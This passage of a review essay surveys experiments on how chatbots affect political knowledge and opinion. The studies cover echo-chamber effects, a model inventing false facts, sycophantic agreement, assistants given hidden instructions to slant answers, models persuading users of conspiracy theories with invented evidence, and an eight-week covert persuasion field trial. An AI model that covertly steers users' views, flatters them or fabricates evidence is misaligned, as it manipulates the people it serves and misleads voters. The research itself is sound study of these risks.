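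Sharma and colleagues measured bias in each person's queries by taking the share that agreed with the person's existing view and subtracting the share that disagreed. Someone with three agreeing queries and two disagreeing ones would score 60 minus 40, or 20 percent. They scored the sentences of the essays the same way. At the end, participants rated two new articles, one from each side, on five-point scales.

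| Average per person | Results page | Chat | Chat with references | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory queries | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% | .01 |
| Shift towards the person's original side, on a six-point scale | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 | .60 |
| Agreeing minus disagreeing sentences in the essay | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% | .998 |
| How much more they agreed with the article on their own side | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 | .002 |
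| How much more they trusted it | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 | .03 |
| How much more extreme the opposing article seemed | 0.53 | 1.11 | 1.08 | .21 |

Chat users asked more one-sided questions. One user called American colleges "disgusting overpriced and greedy" before asking a question. But people made only about three and a half queries each, so a score of 15 percent means roughly half a query more for their own side than for the other. About three quarters of all queries were neutral.

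The evidence is also weaker than the table suggests. Sharma and colleagues tested six hypotheses, each at the usual .05 significance threshold. Rieger and colleagues, who tested ten, divided the threshold by ten. If Sharma and colleagues had divided theirs by six, only the result for agreement with the articles would have been significant, and the result for queries would have narrowly missed the threshold.

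Counting queries also leaves out clicks, which is how people using a results page do most of their choosing. They opened an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that disagreed, so 58 percent of their clicks on articles that took a side went to their own. Chat users had few links to choose from and opened less than one per session. They did spend longer on answers that agreed with them, an average of 117 seconds compared with 79 for those that didn't. Chat may shift people's bias from the links they click to the questions they ask more than it increases that bias.

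### How much of an echo chamber this is

In an echo chamber, people hear their own views repeated and grow surer of them. Sharma and colleagues found good evidence for the first part of this process, since chat users asked for somewhat more content that matched what they already believed. But the users' attitudes didn't harden, and their essays were no more one-sided than those of other participants.

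One reason may be that the chatbot was neutral and drew on balanced documents, so even a loaded question could return both sides. This depends on the chatbot's design. In the researchers' second study, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion led users to ask far more one-sided queries. Another reason may be that the study was too small. Essay scores varied widely from person to person and most groups had fewer than 40 people, so the study could have missed a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points in either direction.

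The ratings of the new articles are the best remaining evidence for an echo chamber, but it's odd that they differed so much when people hadn't changed their minds and had written equally balanced essays. Perhaps people with the results page had just read several opposing articles in full, so another one seemed less strange. If so, the benefit came from reading articles by real opponents, which a neutral summary doesn't replace. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

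The term has since been used even more loosely. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* applies it to people looking for concerts and sports events, a task that didn't involve their opinions, because their queries reflected what they assumed the catalogue contained. Some asked for things it didn't list.

### Wrong answers that few people checked

In *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) coined another term, "chat-chamber", for situations in which people accept a chatbot's unverified answers, particularly when these fit what they already think. They asked 50 people in India and 64 students in Ireland to find out which openly LGBTQ+ politicians had won office in their country, and when. About half used ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and the rest used Google.

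Across all seven questions, ChatGPT users gave a correct answer 12 percent of the time and Google users 67 percent. On the easiest of the Irish questions, about the prime minister and deputy prime minister, 8 of 34 ChatGPT users were right, compared with 18 of 30 Google users. GPT-3.5 made up names and described real politicians as gay though they had never said they were. Some participants found reasons to believe its answers. One pointed to a politician's long hair and marital problems.

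The researchers then interviewed 23 volunteers. Only 2 of the 11 who had used ChatGPT had checked its answers, compared with 10 of the 12 who had used Google. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but the two groups' tasks were not comparable. Google users had to look through several sites to get an answer, and much of what they described as checking was part of that search. ChatGPT users already had an answer and would have had to start a new search elsewhere to check it.

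The study is better evidence of misplaced trust than of an echo chamber, in which people believe answers because they agree with them. Most of the interviewees who gave their politics were liberal, and some welcomed news of gay politicians. But on the question about India's state legislatures, 16 of the 22 wrong answers said that India had never elected an LGBTQ+ member, and a liberal student had no particular reason to want that to be true.

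Jacob and colleagues expect newer models to produce the same effect because they attribute it to trust in the chatbot rather than to its inaccuracy, though they say that others need to test this. They may be right about the trust, but the harm it does still depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. We therefore can't infer much about a more accurate chatbot from one that is wrong on most questions.

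### What people know after chatting and after searching

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested later models on topics that matter to more voters. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, first surveyed 2,499 adults just after the 2024 general election. Nine percent named chatbots as a source of political information over the previous four weeks. When asked directly about chatbot use, 32 percent of chatbot users, or about 13 percent of eligible voters, said they had asked about politics or current affairs.

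For the main experiment, they recruited another 1,147 people and had each of them research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Some used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and others used a search engine without AI features. Before and after their research, participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements on all four topics. Changes on the two topics each person hadn't researched showed how much ratings drifted without research.

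Researching a topic helped people tell true statements from false ones, about equally with the chatbot and the search engine. The benefit was 0.26 on the statistical model's scale, and it differed by only 0.02 between the two tools.

Luettgau and colleagues go further and treat the tools as practically equivalent, but their results don't quite support this. They decided in advance that a difference between −0.05 and 0.05 would be too small to matter. To show equivalence, the 95 percent interval for the difference would have to fit inside that range, but it runs from −0.09 to 0.13. The chatbot's benefit could plausibly be a third smaller than 0.26 or 50 percent larger. A collapse in political knowledge looks very unlikely, but a moderate loss or gain remains possible.

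The experiment also found that researching a topic moved people's political views towards progressive positions and away from conservative ones, by a similar amount with both tools. This similarity doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot was neutral, because we can't tell whether the evidence on these topics favoured progressive positions or both tools were biased towards them.

In follow-up trials with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction detectably changed the average gain in knowledge. But shifts in opposite directions would largely cancel out in an average, so the published analysis can't show whether each person moved towards the side the chatbot was supporting.

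In a summary for the public, the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that fears about elections may be "somewhat exaggerated" and warns that the pattern could change as companies release new models. That conclusion seems fair for accidental misinformation on well-known issues.

In a newer comparison, *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) asked 194 people to list arguments for and against a debated topic, such as school uniforms or vegetarianism, research it with either GPT-5 mini or a search engine, and then list arguments again. Chat users came up with 2.8 new arguments on average and search users with 2.6 (p = .55), and the two groups explained their own opinions equally well, contrary to the paper's prediction that chat users would do worse. About two thirds of each group kept the same attitude. Sixteen percent of chat users and 18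 percent of search users ended with a stronger one, so there was no sign of the hardening expected from an echo chamber.

The researchers measured learning by counting arguments in the second list that hadn't appeared in the first. They had planned to compare the lengths of the lists, but most participants didn't repeat their earlier arguments. Some of the new arguments may have been things people already knew but hadn't written down the first time. The sample was also too small to detect anything less than a medium-sized difference. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen didn't score which way people's questions leaned, so their study doesn't test what Sharma and colleagues found about queries.

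### Why the comparisons disagree

| Study | Chat model | Compared with | Clearest difference | Little or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-4 | Links to the same documents | More one-sided questions in chat | Attitudes, balance of essays |
| Jacob and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Google | Far fewer correct answers with chat | None reported |
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Mistral | Search without AI | Chat slightly quicker | Knowledge, political views |
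| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | GPT-5 mini | A purpose-built search engine | Chat slower | New arguments, reasoning, attitudes |

Improvements in the models probably explain part of why GPT-3.5 misled people while its successors caught up with search in the table. But the tasks also differed. Jacob and colleagues asked about a handful of politicians, some of them in village government, while Luettgau and colleagues asked about issues widely covered in the news. Nobody gave an old model and a new one the same questions, so we can't separate the age of the model from the difficulty of the task. Even GPT-5 mini was no longer a leading model when Yu and Karatoprak Ersen published in August 2026, so we can't assume that any of these results, including the reassuring ones, hold for the chatbots people use now.

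The comparator matters just as much, because a chatbot will usually look good when compared with no help at all. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey gave Americans ChatGPT, Google or no tool for learning about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than those with no tool, but about as much as Google users. For California's 2024 referendums, Ash, Galletta and Opocher compared a chatbot that could consult the official voter guide with a digital voter guide. The chatbot's users were better at answering in-depth questions and less overconfident. A voter guide is long and dull, so it may be easier to improve on than a search engine. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* used Google News as its baseline and reached the conclusion in its title.

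Luettgau and colleagues point out that most search engines now put AI summaries at the top of the page, so fewer and fewer people search without AI. A study that compares a chatbot with today's Google is therefore partly comparing two AI systems.

Finally, results can depend on what researchers ask people to do with their knowledge. Melumad and Yun had people write advice for others after using either a chatbot or ordinary links. Chatbot users wrote shorter and more generic advice. According to the researchers' account in PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, this held even when both groups saw identical facts, and when the comparison was between Google's AI summaries and its standard results. Yet Taylor and Richey found that ChatGPT users understood the material better than Google users. Both findings can be right. A clear summary may make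 a topic easier to understand, but leave people with less to say about it in their own words because they didn't have to combine the information themselves.

The results on time are just as inconsistent. Chat users took 18 minutes rather than 20 in the British trial, but about eight minutes rather than five and a half in Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's. Neither difference is close to that of the resident, who spent six minutes with a chatbot instead of an hour with links. Perhaps people keep going when they are paid to research a topic, but at home they can stop after the first answer. If the main effect of chatbots is to make people stop sooner, experiments that set a research task will tend to miss it.

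### Ten minutes with a chatbot against a deliberative poll

A search engine is convenient to compare chatbots with, but it isn't generally seen as a model of how citizens ought to form opinions. Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) wanted a baseline with a better claim to be one, so *DeliberationBench* uses the deliberative poll.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls in the 1980s. For the congestion charge, organisers would ask a representative random sample of the city's residents for their opinions. They would then give everyone balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups, let them question experts who disagreed with one another, and ask for their opinions again. The change gives an estimate of how the whole city's views might shift if everyone had the time and help to consider the question.

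Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Just over half were about how chatbots should behave, and others included proposals on taxes, benefits, voting rules and energy. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three quarters discussed a set of proposals with the chatbot, which was presented as a discussion partner. The rest talked to it about travel, to show the effect of chatting alone. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

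For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the chats with the average change in the original poll. The chats tended to raise support for proposals when the poll had also raised it. The association was significant for the political proposals (p = .02) and for those about chatbots (p = .01), but p-values don't measure how strong an association is.

People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, which suggests that discussing the policy caused it. But this control group was only about a third the size of the other group, so a weak pattern would have been harder to detect. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants liked some much more than others. GPT-5, for example, got some of the lowest ratings but changed opinions about as much as the rest.

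Unlike the chats, the polls brought people's views closer together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the polls (p = .02). After the chats it grew by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change (p = .71). The overall spread of opinion also narrowed in the polls and widened slightly after the chats, although the widening didn't differ significantly from that in the travel group.

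Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter users where a fellow citizen would disagree, but they didn't test this. A simpler possible explanation is that Republicans meet Democrats in a deliberative poll but not when they talk to a chatbot. Ten minutes is also very little time. Li and colleagues used their reflection chatbot to prepare people for a group discussion, which may be better than using it to replace the group.

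### Whether resembling a poll makes influence legitimate

The poll's main advantage as a standard is that people can accept it without agreeing on the answer. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power disagree about which way a chatbot should move its users, but they might agree that hearing balanced evidence and arguing with fellow citizens is a fair way to change one's mind. The polls also tend to leave people better informed, and participants change their views mostly because of the reasons they hear. If a chatbot consistently moved people in the opposite direction from the polls, its developer would need to explain why.

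A chatbot can match the result of a fair process without using a fair process itself. Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because its standard comes from a procedure, but they compare outcomes. Suppose a deliberative poll had raised support for the congestion charge by one point. A chatbot that hid the cost from commuters could produce the same rise and look legitimate. By the same comparison, an honest chatbot might look suspicious if it lowered support by telling people about a new study in which traffic had simply moved to the side streets.

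Hewitt and colleagues accept much of this. They say that matching shifts don't prove that the same thing happened in people's heads, that a chatbot could sometimes influence people better than a poll does, and that developers shouldn't train models to match the polls. They argue only that a match is an initial reason to view the chatbot's influence favorably. I think it is a weaker reason for any single topic, because a correlation across 65 proposals can hold even if the chatbot is seriously slanted on one or two of them.

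The polls are also open to influence, because somebody writes the briefing material and picks the experts, just as somebody chooses the perspectives that a question-asking chatbot raises. Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. A check on chatbots would be most useful for fast-moving disputes, where an old poll is least reliable. All the data are American, and people elsewhere may have other ideas about what good deliberation looks like.

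The comparison also depends on which features of a deliberative poll a chatbot has to resemble. The six models did fairly well on average shifts in opinion but showed no sign of narrowing the partisan gap as the polls did. The gap is the more telling measure if deliberative polls are valuable partly because opponents listen to each other. But a narrower gap doesn't prove that the influence was good, since people can also converge on a mistake.

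The benchmark is therefore more useful for spotting possible problems than for ruling them out. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large mismatches one at a time. Researchers should read the conversations behind the matches too, because otherwise they would miss a chatbot that misled people in the same direction that opinion moved in the poll.

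## Experiments in which the assistant is given a side

To measure how far a one-sided chatbot can move people's opinions, researchers usually instruct a language model to favour a position, randomly assign people to that version or another, and ask for their opinions before and after. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which the researchers added hidden instructions such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" to everything participants typed. The participants, who didn't know that the chatbot might be biased, used it to learn about obscure topics such as covenant marriage. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* gives the sample as 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats, all using ChatGPT. The biased versions significantly influenced their opinions.

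Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence of cause and effect. But the researchers choose the assistant's slant, so the results show how an assistant could influence the commuter's views, not how often real assistants do so.

The assistant could influence him in at least three ways. It could select facts, reporting what the congestion charge costs drivers but leaving out its benefits for air quality. It could argue openly that he should vote no. Or it could agree with him, praising his suspicions about the council and finding more reasons for them. Most experiments mix these methods, which differ in how easily people notice them and in whether an assistant needs instructions to use them.

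### Rankings and writing assistants

This design predates today's chatbots. In 2015, Epstein and Robertson described the search engine manipulation effect, in which a results page changes votes by ranking pages that favour one candidate at the top. After five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the US and India, they concluded that biased rankings could shift preferences by 20 percent or more, and that a search engine could hide the bias from people. The 20 percent is a relative increase, so a candidate with 50 supporters in a group of 100 would end up with 60. Epstein, Robertson and others later found that warnings about the ranking weakened the effect. Firm opinions may weaken it too, since Rieger, Kulane and colleagues found no clear effect of ranking on views about abortion and obesity.

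Jakesch and colleagues tested the effect of a slanted writing assistant rather than slanted search results. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that they asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant favoured one answer were twice as likely to take that side in their paragraph as people who wrote without AI, and significantly more likely to say they held that opinion.

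*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two larger experiments, with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Attitudes again moved towards the autocomplete suggestions. Information scientist Mor Naaman says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that few people realise a chatbot is pushing them to think a certain way. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warnings before or after writing did not prevent the shift, so telling people may not help much. Perhaps people find it harder to discount an argument after writing it down as their own.

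### A search chatbot that agrees with the user

In their second study, Sharma and colleagues made a search chatbot favor one side. They removed the documents that opposed that side, kept the neutral ones, and instructed GPT-4 to favor the same side. They kept the bias moderate because, in pilot tests, a very biased chatbot recited opinions instead of answering questions, and people lost interest.

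The chatbot leaned towards the existing views of 73 people and against those of another 75. The researchers compared both groups with the 75 people who had searched with a neutral chatbot in the first study. The three groups total 223 people, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 213.

| Average per person | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Disagreeing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
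| Agreeing minus disagreeing queries | 43% | 16% | 12% |
| Agreeing minus disagreeing sentences in the essay | 52% | 35% | 16% |
| Shift towards the person's original side, on a six-point scale | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

People with the agreeing chatbot asked far more one-sided questions (p < .001). This may be because people base each question on the last answer, and these answers came mostly from one side.

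The evidence that their opinions hardened is weaker. The comparison with the neutral chatbot came closest to significance (p = .053), but the researchers had recruited that chatbot's users earlier and had not randomly assigned them alongside the others. The two groups of new participants differed by 0.19 points, which was not significant.

People who used the disagreeing chatbot wrote essays that leaned less than half as far towards their own side as those of people who used the neutral chatbot (p = .05), but their stated opinions hardly changed. They may simply have written with the material they had. A more balanced essay is therefore not proof that a chatbot has broadened someone's thinking.

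People noticed the slant mainly when it went against them. They rated the disagreeing chatbot as significantly more biased against their views than the neutral one, but ratings of the agreeing and neutral chatbots did not differ significantly. In Song and colleagues' study, students also trusted a bot that agreed with them more than one that didn't. Sharma and colleagues measured opinions only at the end of their study, which took about 20 minutes per person, so we don't know how long any change lasted.

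A chatbot can also drift towards agreement when instructed to disagree. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) gave each of 266 Americans one of 50 controversies, such as whether high schools should require community service. Two groups debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to oppose each person's view. For one of these groups, the model also had personal details such as the person's age, occupation and related opinions. A third group read a written argument against their view and could search the web.

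On a five-point scale, people who debated with the standard chatbot changed their rating by 0.87 points on average, and those who debated with the personalised one by 0.93. The readers changed theirs by 0.75, and neither chatbot group differed significantly from them (p = .48 and .34). The researchers also had the model rate the topic after the conversation. Its position had shifted more than the participants' had, by 1.19 points in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalised one, usually towards the middle.

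Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely shifted. But the comparison group also read an opposing argument, so the result only shows that debating with a chatbot added little to the effect of reading one. The measure also doesn't record the direction of change, so someone who became more stubborn counts the same as someone who moved toward the opposing view.

The model's shift toward participants' views is a problem for designers who want a chatbot to challenge people. Participants noticed the shift but underestimated its size. The commuter might take such a shift as a sign that his case against the charge is strong, when the model would have shifted toward many other people's views too.

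### An assistant with no assigned side

Most of these experiments compare one slant with another. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) also tested an assistant with no assigned stance. The researchers asked 616 people in the UK to rate their view of feminism from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Some people then recorded a short statement of their views, while the rest talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers either gave the model no stance or told it to maintain one of two positions, that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, but they never told it to persuade anyone.

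Compared with people who only recorded a statement, those who talked to an assistant with a stance moved towards its position, by 0.96 points for the "not far enough" assistant and 0.38 points for the "too far" assistant. The assistant with no stance moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough" (p = .011).

Frantzi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o argues better for positions it already leans toward. The transcripts fit this explanation. When users disagreed with the "not far enough" assistant, it responded to their reasons in 83 percent of conversations, compared with 25 percent for the "too far" assistant, which also hedged and changed the subject more.

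The two instructions had similar effects on opinion when compared with the assistant with no stance. Telling the model to argue "too far" moved people by 0.75 points, and telling it to argue "not far enough" moved them by 0.59. Much of the apparent asymmetry came from the assistant's starting point.

It isn't clear why the assistant started there. Its training may have given it a slant, or, as the researchers acknowledge, there may be fewer widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far. People who talked for ten minutes also had more time to think than those who recorded a short statement, so reflection could explain some of the 0.37 points. The study covered only one topic and one model, since retired, and measured opinions only right afterwards.

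Some of the assistants were more persuasive than others, but participants rated all three as about equally persuasive. The researchers also looked for what they call social sycophancy, which includes validating users and softening disagreement until it no longer challenges them. They found it in 98 percent of conversations with the assistant that had no stance and 87 percent of those with the other two. This sycophancy made people feel better about the conversation and more convinced that the assistant shared their views, but it did not predict how much their opinions changed.

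That last finding is weak evidence that flattery doesn't persuade, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations contained no flattery. The study does show that an assistant can sound agreeable while moving someone away from their original view.

### How far open argument can go

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, told their models to persuade. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 typed conversations with either a person or an AI model, without being told which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten UK policies, usually for about 14 minutes.

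The researchers measured each effect against a chat about a non-political topic. On a scale from 0 to 100, ordinary people shifted their partners' views by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI models shifted views by about 13 points.

Coaching did not significantly increase the debaters' effect (p = .20). They practised against the AI, studied their old conversations and saw what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect afterwards was 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI's.

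The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted their persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

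This kind of persuasion is open, because people can see what their partner wants them to believe. But persuasion also requires reasons that people can inspect, and few could check 37 claims in 14 minutes. Participants were also poor at sensing false claims, since the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, again compared with an unrelated chat. Everyone communicated by text, so the gap might be different face to face.

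Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations was also undetectable about four and a half months later. A single conversation in spring would probably have little effect on how someone votes on the congestion charge in autumn, but one the evening before the vote could matter.

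It is less clear which people are harder to persuade. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested chatbots that framed issues around political values. Its analysis of conversations with 336 people suggests that those with more extreme views may hold them more firmly when a chatbot disagrees. Yet in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48 percent of the people who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. These findings could both be right, since people can oppose a policy without holding extreme views. Distrust of the chatbot may also make people harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that models persuade less when people see them as politically biased.

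### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Policy questions rarely have a correct answer, so experiments on them can't show whether AI persuasion works better for true claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with conspiracy theories in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each of 3,996 Americans named a theory they were unsure about and had one conversation with a model that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. In three of the four studies, the researchers allowed the models to invent evidence.

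The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
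| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Without the accuracy instruction, the truth had no consistent advantage on average, but it did have one among people who changed their minds a lot. In the first study, 16 percent of those who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it.

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced how much it increased belief in conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, and had no clear effect on debunking. This was partly because GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in 15 percent of conversations. In those conversations, it often argued against the theory instead, and people's belief fell by 14 points on average. In the rest, it still argued for the theory but increased belief only 64 percent as much as standard GPT-4o did.

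GPT-4o could still raise belief with true facts by leaving out context or combining them in a misleading way. When standard GPT-4o promoted a theory, belief rose by 11.5 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations. Models that made more false claims weren't always more persuasive either. Claude made false claims less than half as often as Gemini but raised belief more. This comparison isn't a clean test because the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that checking each sentence of an answer for errors could miss much of what makes the answer misleading.

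Even without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21 percent of the conversations in which the researchers told it to. It argued against the theory in most of the others, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Developers can therefore build some protection against misleading users into the model.

Users' own judgment provided less protection. In the first study, they rated the chatbot that promoted their theory as no more biased than the one that debunked it. They also found its arguments stronger, and it raised their trust in AI more. But they were more careful about what they would say in public. Arguments against a theory reduced the share of people willing to post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while no model arguing for a theory raised that share by more than 9.

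In the first study, after the researchers revealed the deception and a second chatbot rebutted the false claims, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This correction came immediately and addressed exactly what the person had just read, and people would rarely get one like it outside an experiment. The researchers corrected the false claims at the end of each session, so they couldn't measure how long an uncorrected belief would last.

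### What a search assistant does without instructions

A search assistant has to select facts. If a commuter asks what congestion charges have done in other cities, a four-paragraph answer must leave out most of the evidence. *AI's hidden bias* (Yale University, 2026) reports that ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events influenced readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had designed the summaries to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this happened even when the questions were neutral and the answers accurate.

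Assistants can also be agreeable without being instructed to, at least in manner. GPT-4o was agreeable in nearly all of the voice conversations in which it had no stance. It is less certain that assistants also agree in substance without instructions. The model in Jiang and colleagues' experiment moved towards its users' views, but the assistant with no stance on feminism shifted opinions in one direction overall instead of confirming what each person already thought.

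A chatbot usually argues openly for one side only when a developer instructs it to or a user asks it to. The commuter can ask for this unintentionally by posing a one-sided question, such as why the congestion charge is a bad idea.

The next table shows the immediate effects on a common scale, where 100 points is the full range of each study's opinion scale.

| Assistant | Time spent | Shift in opinion |
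|---|---|---|
| No assigned stance (Frantzi and colleagues) | About 10 minutes | 4 |
| Search chatbot that agreed with the user (Sharma and colleagues) | Part of a 20-minute study | 5, not statistically significant |
| Assigned stance but no instruction to persuade (Frantzi and colleagues) | About 10 minutes | 4 or 10, depending on the stance |
| Told to persuade (Hackenburg and colleagues) | About 14 minutes | 13 |
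| GPT-4o told to promote or debunk a conspiracy theory, without the accuracy instruction (Costello and colleagues) | One conversation | 12 to 14 |

The topics and participants differed, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the assistant with no stance shifted people's views less than a third as much as the models that Hackenburg and colleagues instructed to persuade. An unintended slant that shifts views by that amount could matter if the same assistant answers millions of people.

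All of these participants had agreed to spend time on a topic that they or the researchers had chosen. In everyday use, people can ignore politics altogether. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that a chatbot covertly arguing against users' views for eight weeks shifted those views by only 0.034 standard deviations.

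## A field test of hidden influence over eight weeks

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied how a hidden slant affects people who use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a working assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants had four weeks to get used to the assistant and could bring over their preferences from a chatbot they already used.

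In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- For 1,422 people, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.
- Another 1,106 people used the assistant without those instructions.
- The remaining 632 also used the unmodified assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

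The assistant had hidden instructions to wait until a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or poverty, and then add one or two sentences for or against a basic income. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted naturally. For example, someone who asked for help with a budget after losing a job might get the budget and then a comment that a basic income would be a fairer safety net, or that it would be unaffordable.

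The researchers chose basic income because politicians rarely discuss it, so few Americans have firm views on it, and because everyday questions about work and money give an assistant openings to mention it. They also paid people for each week with at least ten conversations. These choices should have made it easier to change people's minds.

### One open conversation had ten times the effect

The final survey asked three questions about basic income, and the researchers combined the answers into an index. They also treated one question, about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical vote, counting support as a yes and any other answer as a no. The table shows the shift away from people's original views.

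| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on the index, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95 percent interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on the imaginary ballot, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95 percent interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The hidden arguments had a barely detectable effect. The result on the index was statistically significant in the preregistered test (p = .025), but the researchers tested only for movement in the intended direction, and the 95 percent interval touches zero. The one-point shift on the ballot could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no clear effect and no sign that one was building up.

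The timing of the final survey favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas participants might have read the hidden arguments weeks earlier. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for a month later because the hidden arguments had so little effect, and we therefore don't know how much of the 21-point shift lasted. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment on immigration in which the effect of one persuasive chatbot conversation shrank by about two fifths over five weeks.

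### Few openings, and little effect when they came

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the first group to see the hidden arguments, but after five weeks only a third had seen any mention of basic income. They then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. By the end, 60 percent of the first group had seen basic income mentioned, and 44 percent had seen the assistant argue its assigned side. The assistant had brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

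This rarity explains only part of the weak result. To estimate the effect on people who did encounter the arguments, the researchers divided the overall effect by the 51-percentage-point increase in exposure that the hidden instructions caused among people who took the final survey. They did this rather than simply compare people who encountered the arguments with those who didn't, because people who often discuss money and work may differ in other ways. The estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

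Opinions also did not shift more among the third of participants predicted to give the assistant the most chances to persuade them. The researchers based this prediction on conversations from the first four weeks. That third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third.

The arguments may have been too short. The sentences naming basic income typically came to 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Their effect may also have worn off quickly. Among people who had given the assistant a chance to make the arguments within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect was 0.14 standard deviations for those who saw them. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers did not plan that comparison and people's own behaviour determined who was in it.

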